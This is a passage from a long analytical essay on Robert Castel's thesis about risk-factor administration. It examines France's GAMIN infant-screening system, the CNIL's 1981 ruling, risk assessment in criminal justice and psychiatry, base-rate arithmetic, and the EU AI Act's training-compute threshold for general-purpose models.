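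Disabled people were already being sorted in this way, and the Sénat text supports Castel better here than his own chapter does. Someone who could not work in an ordinary firm could enter a sheltered workshop, which paid a wage, only if their capacity for work reached a certain percentage of normal capacity. The government set this percentage by decree. The law provided work-help centres for people who could not work in a workshop either. Families also had a financial reason to cooperate, because the authorities could suspend a disabled child's allowance if the parents did not follow the commission's recommendations. But the law also stated a preference for ordinary schools and workplaces wherever a person's abilities allowed, and it let the state help employers pay for adapting machines.

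Castel speculated that administrators could do the same with exceptionally gifted people, who suffer only from "a handicap of excess", and then with any difference they could define. He thought computers made this technically possible and the rest was "a matter of political will", though he admitted that nobody had yet used the technique in a politically scandalous way. In the most extreme version, planners would predict people's abilities so well that society would need neither repression nor assistance. Castel called this a myth, but "a myth whose logic is already at work" in recent decisions about prevention.

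That phrase is hard to test, because almost any use of records could count as a sign of the logic. Castel's later work also explains social division differently. According to Martin, in a 1991 essay Castel placed people by the security of their work and the strength of their ties to family and community. He thought mass unemployment and weaker families had left more people vulnerable or isolated since the mid-1970s. No administrator assigns anyone to these positions. Castel may have been right about disabled people, but the wider division seems to have kept developing blindly, as he had first described.

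### What Castel concluded thirty years later

In his 1981 introduction, Castel wrote that he was reconstructing a tendency. His evidence covered only psychiatry and neighbouring fields, and he offered his remarks about society in general as hypotheses. The Socialists had just come to power in France, and he thought it too early to say whether this would change anything.

In his 2011 preface, Castel was much more confident that events had proved him right. He recalled that in 1981 risk factors had seemed to belong to a few areas, such as health, social services and delinquency, though he admitted that this might have reflected his own ignorance. By 2011 he thought almost anything could be a risk factor. He did not think this justified paranoia, since preventive medicine works because doctors can use information collected long before an illness begins. His questions about who combines the data,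 where, how and for what purpose are more useful than his general verdict, because an official should be able to answer them about any particular scheme.

His verdict depends partly on treating every public fear as confirmation. He includes ecological dangers and says that people now live in a "risk society", a term from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. But as Chantraine and Cauchie explain, Beck was writing about industrial catastrophes that nobody can calculate or insure against, because the damage has no clear limits. Officials who build profiles need hazards common enough that they can count past cases, so growing fear of catastrophe is not evidence that they rely more on risk factors.

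In the preface, Castel also hypothesized that people would face growing pressure to develop their own potential and manage their lives like a business. He suggested that this trend might complement the management of risk factors, with administrators controlling some groups from a distance while psychologists, trainers and employers worked closely on individuals. His claim that "there is no longer a subject" applies only to control from a distance.

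### What would count against each claim

Castel's examples satisfy different claims, so a scheme may support some claims and contradict others. What people do in practice also matters, because a right to overrule a computer is poor evidence against claim 6 if practitioners hardly ever use it.

| Claim | Practice or tendency in the early 1980s? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk is independent of a particular danger | Practice | Officials act only after someone has found a symptom, a harmful act or a conflict in the case itself |
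| 2. The target is a combination of factors | Practice when selecting cases, doubtful afterwards | Cases with identical records receive different decisions because someone looked into each one |
| 3. Surveillance needs no presence | Practice, once someone has collected the data | Nobody can select a case without first examining it for that purpose |
| 4. Grounds for intervention multiply without limit | Mostly tendency | The list of factors stays short, or officials remove those that predict badly |
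| 5. Assessment separates from treatment | Practice in a growing number of situations | Those who assess a case remain responsible for dealing with it |
| 6. Practitioners become subordinate to administrators | Mostly tendency | Practitioners help to set the criteria, control how others use their findings, or regularly overrule the result |
| 7. People follow different paths according to their profiles | Practice for disabled people, tendency for everyone else | Everyone selected receives the same response, or people can choose and change their own path |

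## GAMIN, the French child screening system behind the argument

GAMIN was a computer system that the French health ministry used in the 1970s to pick out infants who might need help. The name stood for *Gestion automatisée de médecine infantile* (automated management of infant medicine), and *gamin* is also French for "kid". Most of Castel's evidence on selection by abstract factors came from GAMIN, though he gives it barely a page. Other accounts from the time show that it selected children much as he says, but that doctors, social workers and local politicians had more power over it than he suggests.

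In *Le système GAMIN*, Hoffsaes (1982) drew on interviews with the system's designers and the activists who fought it. She explains that the ministry was looking for a new task for its maternal and child protection service (PMI). The government had created PMI in 1945 to reduce infant mortality, which fell from 60 per thousand in 1948 to 12.6 in 1976. The ministry turned PMI towards preventing disability and decided to concentrate on the groups most exposed to it. It would identify these groups by statistics, a method that had already worked in commerce.

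Parliament passed a law on 15 July 1970 that required doctors to issue health certificates at compulsory examinations of young children. Families had to present the certificates to receive their allowances. Neither the law nor the debates on it mentioned priority groups. Officials added those and the computer file of "children at risk" in a June 1973 circular to local administrators. Administrators therefore designed the system, as Castel's argument would predict, and they did so without a public debate about its purpose.

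### From the certificate to the visit

Julie, a hypothetical girl, is born in Lyon in 1975 to an unmarried sixteen-year-old student. When Julie is eight days old, a doctor examines her and fills in the first certificate. One part goes to the family allowance office, which can then pay her mother. The other, with the medical findings and social details such as the parents' occupations and nationality, goes to the local PMI service.

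PMI staff enter the certificate into the file, and the computer compares it with a list of criteria. The model behind the list used about 170 medical and social risk factors, according to the *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982) of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Some criteria came straight from the certificate, and the program generated others by combining entries. If the age, marital status and occupation of Julie's mother together match a criterion, the computer prints a card that lists Julie as a "priority child" and gives the reasons, even though Julie is healthy.

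The local service reads the card and decides what to do. It may conclude that no visit is needed, or that a visit would be useful but nobody is free to make it. It may also contact the family's doctor or send someone to the home. In Julie's case a social worker goes, finds that a grandmother looks after the baby during the day, and sees no problem. The social worker fills in a return form so staff can update the file. The process starts again with the certificates for Julie's ninth and twenty-fourth months.

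Castel shortens this, writing that the alert was automatic and that a specialist "will be sent to visit the family". Only the printing of the card was automatic, but he gets the order of events right. Nobody had complained about Julie's family or found anything wrong with her, and the social worker came because of what was on record. Similarly, laws that use training compute to select AI models for closer scrutiny can do so before anyone has found anything wrong with them.

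Another official purpose of GAMIN, which Castel leaves out, was to help PMI check that children with a known disability or illness were getting treatment. If the doctor had found a heart defect, Julie might have received a card as a follow-up to that diagnosis. Only the alerts based on social facts or on a family's medical history fit Castel's idea of predetection, in which officials act before anyone has noticed a symptom. There are no figures on what share of the alerts were of this kind.

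Accounts disagree about when GAMIN started. The CNIL gives 1973, the year of the circular, while Hoffsaes says the ministry introduced it gradually from 1974. Castel's date of 1976 must be too late, since social workers in Paris were already refusing to cooperate at the end of 1974. GAMIN eventually operated in 34 French *départements* (Hoffsaes counts 35), where about 60 per cent of the country's young children lived.

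### Faults in the records and the criteria

PMI received more than 90 per cent of the certificates from the compulsory examinations at birth, but Hoffsaes reports that it received far fewer of those for the ninth and twenty-fourth months. A child who became ill or whose family got into difficulty after the first week could easily be missing from the later files. Many doctors also left out information that might harm a child if it became known, because they could not control what PMI would do with it.

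The CNIL found that some entries recorded facts and others depended on the judgement of the doctor who filled in the certificate. The program could therefore give different results for the same baby depending on which doctor examined it. Practitioners also disagreed about the national list of criteria. After they criticised it as too rigid, the ministry let each *département* write its own. Most of the local lists closely resembled the original, which suggests either that the criteria were better than their critics claimed or that the *départements* lacked the means to devise others.

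Inspectors pointed out another weakness in the social data. Parents supplied the data themselves, and social workers checked it only for children the computer had already selected. If the certificate wrongly said Julie's mother lived alone, the visit would correct the mistake. But if it wrongly described a neglected baby's home as comfortable, the computer would print no card and nobody would visit. So false alarms could come to light while missed cases stayed hidden, the reverse of what happened when psychiatrists confined patients.

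The cards also took so long to produce that PMI teams sometimes had to decide without them whether to follow a child. Where a service had enough staff, its usual contacts with families and doctors seemed to work better than the computer. GAMIN appears to have been most useful to understaffed services, but these were also the least able to make the visits it suggested.

Neither Hoffsaes nor the CNIL says how many selected children turned out to need help, or how many children in need the criteria missed. The criticisms above therefore show that the data were poor, but they don't establish how badly the system predicted. Even a crude list can find children in difficulty more often than random visits would. The ministry spent a little over 10 million francs on GAMIN, excluding the running costs that the *départements* paid, apparently without settling whether the system found these children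 more often than random visits would have.

### How practitioners and local councils resisted

Social workers in Paris and the neighbouring Val-de-Marne began the opposition in late 1974. With almost unanimous support from their colleagues, they decided not to answer the priority cards. In 1976 one of their unions, the CFDT, published a pamphlet called *GAMIN... à risques !*, which used the system's own vocabulary against it. The opposition spread, and about a third of the *départements* that used GAMIN saw some kind of resistance. The ministry responded by giving the system a duller name, "automated processing of health certificates".

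Hoffsaes thinks the social workers were first of all defending their profession. The system sent them instructions and asked them for information that doctors would then control. They also objected that a child labelled "at risk" might be treated in ways that made the prediction come true. Most of them did not work under PMI, which made it easier to refuse. The specialist children's nurses, who did report to PMI doctors, went along with the system, some reluctantly and some enthusiastically.

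Not all the doctors opposed GAMIN. The medical unions did, and the doctors' professional body worried about secrecy, but a few PMI doctors argued for it as a way of giving every child equal attention. Even some unwilling doctors admitted that the certificates had improved their dealings with hospitals. PMI had also gained staff. Parents mostly stayed out of the argument, although activists tried hard to involve them. The ministry did not publish a leaflet for parents until 1978, so their silence is poor evidence that they approved.

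Local politicians had the most effective means of resistance, because the elected council in each *département* paid PMI's running costs and the ministry could not force it to fund the system. Morbihan's council refused the money in January 1979, and Haute-Garonne's did the same in June 1980. In Loire-Atlantique, PMI doctors declined to take responsibility for GAMIN and the council withheld funds. Activists there asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the system. They lost, but they had also complained to the data protection authority.

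Simone Veil, the health minister for much of this time, disliked GAMIN because she feared for civil liberties. She kept it, but commissioned a report from government inspectors. In 1977 they concluded that the system was neither secure nor effective, since measures to protect the data made it less useful. They still recommended strengthening it. The ministry then froze its expansion until a new law on computer files could take effect.

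### Why the CNIL objected

The law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL (*Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés*), an independent authority whose members included parliamentarians and senior judges. Public bodies had to ask for its opinion before processing named people's data by computer. The health ministry submitted GAMIN in August 1980, and on 16 June 1981 the CNIL gave an unfavourable opinion on the system's main purpose, selecting children and following them up. It allowed the ministry to keep producing anonymous statistics. The government could have tried to override the opinion through the Conseil d'État, but it had never done so with a CNIL opinion and did not do so here.

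The CNIL considered GAMIN under the first three articles of the law. Each raised a different problem.

| Article of the 1978 law | What it required | The CNIL's view of GAMIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing must serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties | Reservations about selecting children by computer |
| 2 | An official may not base a decision that involves judging someone's conduct solely on a computer profile | No breach, because the PMI doctor made the decision |
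| 3 | People may learn and challenge the information and reasoning behind computer results used against them | Reservations, because the criteria were so mixed |

In its 1982 report, the CNIL accepts that the model usually gave consistent indications about a child's situation, but finds that the model had its own uncertainties. The CNIL does not explain which of the interests in Article 1 the selection harmed. Its reasoning under Article 3 is also brief, but a plausible reading is that parents could hardly challenge a result that mixed facts with doctors' opinions and combined them into new criteria. Julie's mother could dispute her own recorded age, but would struggle to dispute the claim that her age, studies and marital status together made Julie a priority.

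It is hard to tell whether the CNIL objected to any system of this kind or only to a bad one. The 1982 report rejects GAMIN "in its present state", and engineers and officials could have fixed faults such as missing certificates and slow printing. But the CNIL's later *4e rapport annuel 1982-1983* describes the objection to computer selection as a reservation of principle. Hoffsaes quotes a further reason from the opinion, that the 1970 law had not expressly provided for automatic processing. That would have been a reason to go back to parliament even if the system had worked perfectly.

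Politics probably contributed to the CNIL's opinion. The Socialists had just won power, and Hoffsaes thinks the CNIL saw a good opportunity to prove its independence. It had recently avoided a direct clash with the interior ministry over identity cards, while GAMIN was unpopular and involved only the health ministry. The CNIL also never heard from the PMI doctors who liked the system, because the ministry had not asked them to speak. These circumstances explain the opinion's timing and perhaps its firmness, but the faults it listed were real.

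Castel mentions the ruling in his twelfth note. He hints that the change of government explains its date, and claims that the commission condemned only the danger that confidential data might leak, "not … the technological apparatus itself". The CNIL's own account contradicts him. The commission noted the ministry's guarantees on data security, then deliberately went further and examined the logic of the system. Its main objection was to the automated selection of children, which Castel thought was the new element. Had he reported this correctly, he would have had to explain how a public authority could stop the mechanism he described as the future of prevention.

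### The rule on automated decisions

Article 2 addressed the fear that a computer would judge people, but it covered only decisions that officials based on a profile alone. The CNIL was willing to call the priority card a profile, but because the PMI doctor could ignore the card, it was just one element in a human decision.

That reasoning works for Julie, whose card a doctor read, but less well for a child who had no card. Unless a neighbour, a hospital or the family's own doctor raised a concern, nobody at PMI might consider that child, and the computer's list would in practice have been the final decision. A rule about the final decision gives little protection against mistakes in choosing which cases a human will look at.

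The European Union adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive, and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. France rewrote its 1978 law that year, and AFCDP's *La loi Informatique et Libertés et les décrets* reproduces the new version. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's interests. Like the French rule, Article 22 does not cover decisions based only partly on automated processing.

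In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. For GAMIN, the result of that test would depend on whether PMI teams nearly always followed the cards, which would have made the human decision a formality. Some cards went unanswered and some teams acted before the cards arrived, which suggests that the decision was more than a formality.

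### What replaced the priority card

The CNIL gave the ministry a year to change the system and later added six months. The ministry kept GAMIN running at first, but stopped printing priority cards in June 1982 and destroyed the files of selected children. It then proposed a new general system, which the CNIL approved on 15 March 1983.

The new system kept both original aims, finding individual children at risk and producing statistics, but separated the data for each. According to the CNIL, one file held names and other administrative details, and staff had to destroy a child's named record when the child turned six. Another held medical and social information without names. The two files were not linked, so the computer could no longer match a risk profile to an address. The ministry expected the change to take three or four years. Until then, the 34 *départements* could use a modified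 GAMIN that no longer printed the cards.

The separation hindered research because nobody could follow the same child's health from birth to the age of two. The CNIL therefore allowed a three-year experiment in ten *départements*, using a coded key to link each child's three certificates. Someone who knew a child's identity could find the medical record, but nobody could identify a child from an anonymous record. The CNIL restricted the information to local health services and medical researchers.

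In July 1983 the CNIL also approved SAGE, a local version of GAMIN that an organisation in Meurthe-et-Moselle had been running since 1974. SAGE printed a card for every child, which was then compared with a grid the PMI doctor had drawn up to reveal abnormalities. The CNIL stressed that the doctor, not the computer, decided what to do next, but it had said the same of GAMIN in 1981. The more important differences were probably that the doctor had written the criteria and that every child had a card. SAGE also had to keep names and medical information in separate files.

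These changes are a problem for Castel's argument, but they do not refute it. GAMIN selected children largely as he described, but his claim that practitioners were becoming completely subordinate fits the system much less well. Doctors controlled what went into the certificates, PMI teams could disregard the cards, and social workers refused to answer them.

This power was mostly the power to obstruct. The ministry never negotiated with the social workers over GAMIN's purpose, and it used their objections mainly to adjust the system. It also treated doctors and social workers differently. When doctors complained about medical secrecy, officials made the chief PMI doctor responsible for the file and, on paper, free to refuse a superior's request for information. Social workers gained nothing comparable, so the administrator who took control of their information was often a doctor.

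## What later psychiatry and criminal justice show

The health ministry apparently never established how well GAMIN predicted which children would need help. Prisons, parole boards and psychiatric hospitals offer better evidence about Castel's argument, because researchers have followed many of the people whom officials and doctors assessed there. Their studies help to show whether professionals stopped judging individuals once they had risk factors to use, as Castel expected, and whether those factors predict any better than the professionals did. Castel gave no figures on the second question.

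### The new penology

The strongest support for Castel's argument came from the United States, where Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon in 1992 described a "new penology" that they thought had emerged during the 1970s and 1980s. Courts and prisons had traditionally described offenders in moral or clinical terms and tried to punish or reform them. Feeley and Simon argued that officials now described offenders in terms of statistical probabilities, grouped them by risk and tried to manage each group cheaply. Slingeneyer (2007), in *The new penology*, links this shift to Castel's claim that a combination of factors was replacing the person.

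One sign of the change was the term "career criminal". It sounds like the older "habitual offender", but officials who use it care less about why a man keeps offending than about how likely he is to do it again. Parole changed too. A parole officer used to help a former prisoner back into his community and could keep track of him through his home and job. In the new penology, as Slingeneyer summarises it, many parolees have neither, so the officer first has to find them. He has to rely on the penal system's own techniques, such as drug tests.

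Specialists in violence described almost exactly the change that Castel had said was happening. Pratt (2001), in *Dangerosité, risque et technologies du pouvoir*, quotes a 1988 review by Duckitt, who recalled that ten years earlier his colleagues had treated dangerousness as a real attribute of the individual and a category of clinical diagnosis. They had since replaced it with the risk of violence, a statistical concept that does not refer to any such attribute.

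In 2003 Feeley and Simon acknowledged that the new penology had not become the "language of the public, the media or the politicians", who still talked about crime in moral terms. Slingeneyer adds that even in the experts' version, officials still punish an individual, though they see him as a member of a risk group.

### Dangerous offenders and risky individuals

Many politicians went on passing laws against dangerous people. Pratt follows these laws from the 1890s, when jurists worried about sane criminals whom no ordinary punishment seemed to deter. An English act of 1908 let courts impose preventive detention on an offender who had at least three previous convictions since the age of 16 and had persistently led a dishonest or criminal life. Courts made much of this judgement by counting convictions on a record, long before administrators had computers.

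For decades, courts hardly used these powers. In New Zealand they declared only 605 people habitual criminals in the 40 years to 1945. English courts sent 325 people to preventive detention between 1928 and 1945, only seven of them for violent crimes. Judges could already impose long sentences under ordinary law, and Pratt thinks democratic governments also did not want to resemble Fascist Italy or Nazi Germany, which had used indefinite detention heavily. Those governments still refused to give up the powers.

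From the 1970s, legislators in English-speaking countries revived these laws and aimed them mainly at violent and sexual offenders. They also became more interested in what a person might do than in how many crimes he had committed. This revival suggests that risk factors did not simply replace dangerousness. Pratt argues that statistical methods helped to bring the laws back, because clinicians had lost credibility as forecasters and the new methods seemed able to predict crimes. An assessor could profile the dangerous population and see how closely an offender matched it.

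Parole boards and other administrative bodies adopted the statistical methods most readily, while courts went on relying on clinical diagnosis. Pratt concludes that statistical prediction supplemented the older methods of reforming and watching individuals but did not replace them. He also thinks governments promised more protection against rare crimes by dangerous offenders, which citizens can do little to guard against, while leaving citizens to deal with more of the everyday risk of common crime through neighbourhood watch schemes and private security. But he admits that courts still seldom used the dangerous-offender laws, so these laws are better evidence of what politicians wanted to promise than of how officials handled most cases.

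The evidence from psychiatry covers more of everyday practice. Rose (1998), in *Governing risky individuals*, agrees with Castel that forensic psychiatrists, who work with offenders, had widely moved from dangerousness to risk. But he finds that mental health professionals were trying both to reduce the total amount of risk and to find "particular risky individuals". Public debate concentrated on a few people who seemed monstrous and beyond help, which led to new demands for preventive detention.

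Rose's *Az őrület kockázata* ("The Risk of Madness") is a longer version of the argument, revised from lectures he gave in the 1990s. It describes how judging whether a mentally ill person was dangerous went from being a job for a fairly small number of forensic psychiatrists to being central to the work of nearly everyone in mental health care. When a patient attacked somebody, people assumed that a professional could have prevented it and looked for one to blame. Rose thinks this readiness to blame placed new political demands on mental health professionals.

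Rose also describes proposals to detain people for what they were rather than for anything they had done. The British government took up this idea around 2000 with a programme in England for what it called dangerous people with severe personality disorder. It opened special units in high-security prisons and hospitals. For a person to qualify, assessors had to diagnose a severe personality disorder, find a high probability of serious offending, and explain how that particular person's disorder might lead him to violence.

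*Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* (Chow, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of antisocial and violent outcomes, which covered 83,418 people with personality disorders in ten countries. Studies like these can show how much more often people with a diagnosis become violent than people without one, but an assessor cannot use them to tell which people with the diagnosis will become violent.

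### Scores that lead to treatment

Feeley and Simon thought that officials who managed offenders by risk would lose interest in changing them. In Canada, however, officials used risk scores to decide whom to treat and how. *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007), a paper from the Canadian public safety department, sets out three principles that psychologists developed in the 1980s. Treatment should concentrate on higher-risk offenders, address the needs that contribute to their offending, and be delivered in a way that suits the offender.

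The method depends on distinguishing static factors, such as past convictions, which cannot change, from dynamic factors, such as heavy drinking, which can. Suppose a prisoner has three previous convictions, drinks heavily and has never held a job. His convictions help to put him in a high-risk group, but staff can also use his drinking and lack of work to decide which programmes to offer him.

In *Criminogenic needs and the transformative risk subject* (2005), Hannah-Moffat uses this history to argue against the new penology. She thinks its supporters generalised from an early kind of risk assessment based on fixed characteristics. In the later kind, the offender becomes a "transformative risk subject", whom officials define by risk factors but also expect to change. Castel suggested in 2011 that close psychological work and management from a distance might apply to different groups, but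 staff in Canada used both on the same prisoner.

Scoring a prisoner also involved a lot of personal judgement. Hannah-Moffat and Shaw (2001), in *Situation risquée*, examined the assessment that Canadian federal prisons introduced in 1994 for new inmates. To identify a prisoner's needs, staff answered about 250 questions in seven areas, including employment, family, friends and drug use, and used the answers to write a plan for his sentence. Some questions were factual, such as whether he had a bank account or belonged to sports teams or church groups. Others required staff to make a judgement, such as whether his sexual preferences were "inappropriate". Hannah-Moffat and Shaw object that these questions measure how closely someone conforms to white, middle-class habits, and that having no bank account may only show that a person is poor.

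They also object to attaching a group's rate to one person, as when an official says that a prisoner, Sue, has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending. That statement is acceptable if it means that about 30 out of 100 people with Sue's score reoffended. It is a mistake if the official thinks he has measured something inside Sue, or assumes that a factor associated with crime must have caused it. Unemployment might predict reoffending without causing it, in which case finding Sue a job would not reduce her risk.

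The Canadian system only partly fits Castel's account. The staff who asked the assessment questions had not necessarily designed them, and critics complained that staff spent more time at their computers than with prisoners. This supports his claim that practitioners were losing control. But assessment led straight to treatment, whereas Castel had expected the two to separate. Prisoners could also change their path by completing programmes, though not entirely freely, because officials could send those who refused to a maximum-security prison or deny them parole.

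### Combining a list of factors with an interview

Many psychiatrists and psychologists now assess violence by a method called structured professional judgement. A widely used guide, the HCR-20, lists 20 factors. Ten concern the person's history, such as earlier violence, five concern his present mental state, and five concern his future circumstances, such as where he will live. A typical assessment goes like this:

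1. The assessor reads the records and interviews the person.
2. She rates each factor as present, partly present or absent, following written definitions.
3. She decides which factors matter in this case. Two men may both drink heavily, for example, but only one of them may have been violent when drunk.
4. She describes how the person might come to be violent, against whom and in what circumstances.
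5. She judges how much supervision and treatment he needs and plans it.

The list reminds her of factors she might otherwise forget, and the interview helps her understand how they work in this person's life. She may add up the ratings, but the total does not decide the case, so she can allow for facts that no list includes. For example, she can lower her estimate for a man with a long record of assaults if a stroke has left him unable to walk. The same discretion also lets her lower it for a poor reason, such as his charm in the interview.

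Andrews, Bonta and Wormith (2006), in *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment*, likewise include professional discretion among the principles of the Canadian approach. But discretion improves prediction only if experts usually know when to depart from the score.

### Do formulas predict better than experts?

Criminologists were using factors to predict behaviour long before Castel wrote. Ernest Burgess's tables of the late 1920s gave a prisoner a point for each favourable characteristic, and prisoners with more points were more likely to succeed on parole. In 1930 Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck gave different weights to different factors. But the arithmetic soon became unmanageable. When Hermann Mannheim and Leslie Wilkins studied young offenders in England in 1955, they found 60 factors that correlated significantly with later success or failure. Checking how far these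 overlapped would have required more than 1,200 further correlations, which they did not have the resources to calculate. Castel was right that computers made a difference, but they mainly helped administrators apply an older idea.

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical methods were more accurate and more efficient than clinical ones. In the definition Pratt quotes, a statistical prediction comes from applying an equation or table to the data, without a skilled clinician weighing the information or drawing conclusions from it. Meehl wrote that a clerk could make the prediction once the data were ready.

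Researchers have since compared the two methods many times. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical predictions were on average about 10 per cent more accurate. Statistical prediction did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, the two methods seem to have performed about equally well. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl's 1996 survey of 136 such studies, had already concluded that the statistical method was almost always as good or better.

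This is good evidence that experts should not casually overrule a well-tested formula. But 10 per cent is an average across many kinds of prediction, and it would not turn a poor forecast of violence into a good one. The comparison is also about how people combine information, not how they collect it. A formula may include a rating that a psychiatrist could make only by talking to the patient. So the results do not show that administrators can do without practitioners, but they suggest that a practitioner's overall impression is often the weakest part of an assessment.

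Seena Fazel and colleagues published a review of violence risk instruments in 2012, covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. The instruments were better at identifying people who would not reoffend violently than people who would. Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, responded that psychologists could predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. That is possible, but only new data could show whether it helps. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. Staff there use the instruments routinely, but the researchers started from the view that the extent and quality of the evidence for them were uncertain.

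### Why most people flagged would not be violent

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 50 people in a population of 1,000 will be violent, a base rate of 5 per cent. Suppose also that a test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning it flags 80 per cent of the people who will be violent, and a specificity of 80 per cent, meaning it clears 80 per cent of those who will not.

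| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test flags** | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| **Test clears** | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 230 people, but only 40 of them, or 17 per cent, will be violent. The other 190 are false alarms. They outnumber the true cases because 20 per cent of a large group is more than 80 per cent of a small one. In general:

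Share of flagged people who will be violent = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The share of flagged people for whom the test is correct is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.17. If the base rate were 20 per cent, the share of the Baxstrom patients who assaulted someone, the same test would be correct for half of the people it flagged.

The test is still informative, because the people it flags are more than three times as likely to be violent as the average person in the population and about 13 times as likely as the people it clears. If officials offer everyone flagged a monthly visit from a nurse, they will reach 40 of the 50 people who would otherwise be violent, and the other 190 people flagged will lose little. Detaining everyone flagged would mean locking up those 190 people, who would have harmed nobody.

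Arithmetic alone does not rule out detention. Detaining all 230 would mean fewer than five needless confinements for each attack prevented, so someone who would accept nine should detain them all. But most legal systems refuse to treat a person's liberty this way. They normally imprison people for what they have done, whereas each of the 230 would lose his freedom because of what other people with similar scores went on to do.

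The same base rate applies to a psychiatrist, so the test's false alarms are not a reason for him to decide without it. If he were right about 80 per cent of violent people and 80 per cent of harmless ones, he too would wrongly select 190 harmless people. For even half of his selections to be right, while still finding 40 of the 50 violent people, he would have to clear about 96 per cent of the harmless ones. In Cocozza and Steadman's New York study, the people whom psychiatrists called dangerous were no more likely to be arrested for violence than the others. An objection to detaining people on a 17 per cent chance of violence therefore applies to detention based on a psychiatrist's prediction as well as a test's.

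Using two methods in turn can help. Suppose a psychiatrist interviews the 230 people flagged, and his judgement is also 80 per cent accurate for each group. He would select 32 of the 40 who will be violent and 38 of the 190 who will not, so 46 per cent of those he selected would be violent. But the two methods together would miss 18 of the original 50. The calculation assumes his mistakes are unrelated to those of the test. If he relies on the same file, he will probably repeat many of the test's mistakes.

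### What it takes to validate a factor

To find out how well a risk factor predicts an outcome, researchers need many comparable cases with known outcomes. They have to define the outcome, decide how long to wait for it, and record it for people with and without the factor. If they record it only for people with the factor, they can count false alarms but not missed cases.

Researchers also need enough cases of the harm to measure a test's accuracy. In the invented population of 1,000, only 50 people became violent. If a test flagged 40 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between about 67 and 89 per cent. For a harm that struck one person in 10,000, researchers would have to follow half a million people to observe 50 cases. Nobody can measure accuracy this way for catastrophes that have never happened, including the ones people fear from AI models.

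Deciding which cases are comparable is harder. The Canadian prison service developed and tested its assessment on a mostly white, male population and then used it on women and Indigenous prisoners. Hannah-Moffat and Shaw point out that women in prison had more often experienced abuse than men and were more often the main carers for children, so the same answer could mean something different for them. Researchers could study each group separately, but each study would have fewer cases, and if they kept adding details about a person, they would eventually find no one else who matched.

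They should also test a formula on people whose records they did not use to build it. If they try enough factors, some will match past outcomes by chance and fail to predict outcomes in the next group. Even a formula that passes this test may stop working later if policing, treatment or the population changes.

Officials can also make a prediction harder to check by acting on it. If they detain everyone a test flags, its false alarms stay hidden, as the asylum psychiatrists' did. If they give those people treatment that works, fewer will become violent and the test will look less accurate than it was. Prison staff who expect trouble from a high-risk inmate may treat him in a way that provokes it, which makes the test look more accurate. To avoid this, researchers would have to check the test's predictions before anyone acts on them, or leave alone some of the people it flags, which is hard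 to justify when the predicted harm is a killing.

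## How a compute threshold selects AI models

Prison psychologists can look up what earlier prisoners with a given score went on to do. The legislators who wrote the EU's AI Act had no such record when they decided which general-purpose models needed special precautions. They set a threshold for training compute, which a developer can calculate before the model exists.

### The European procedure

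The Act targets "systemic risk", which comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and could spread widely through the products built on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

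Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will cross it. Companies reserve computers for a large run well in advance, so they will usually know before training begins that they will cross the threshold.

The company can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to show this, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. But a company that notifies before training has no model to test, so it can only forecast those capabilities. The English prisoners who had to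 prove that they were no longer dangerous faced a similar difficulty, with much more at stake.

If the argument fails, or the company does not make one, the model goes on a public list and Article 55 applies. The company may still train and sell the model, but it must evaluate it by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

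The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. It must give facts and reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that a majority of the members must agree, or at least 31 of the 60. A company whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

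An alert about a concrete risk requires experts to identify a particular danger in a particular model, so it is closer to the older psychiatry than to the management of risk factors. The Act therefore uses both methods, but only the compute threshold works automatically.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal in July 2026, amended the Act but kept the 10²⁵ presumption.

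### The American thresholds

American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the training compute of the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it crosses the tenfold gap between the thresholds in about 20 months.

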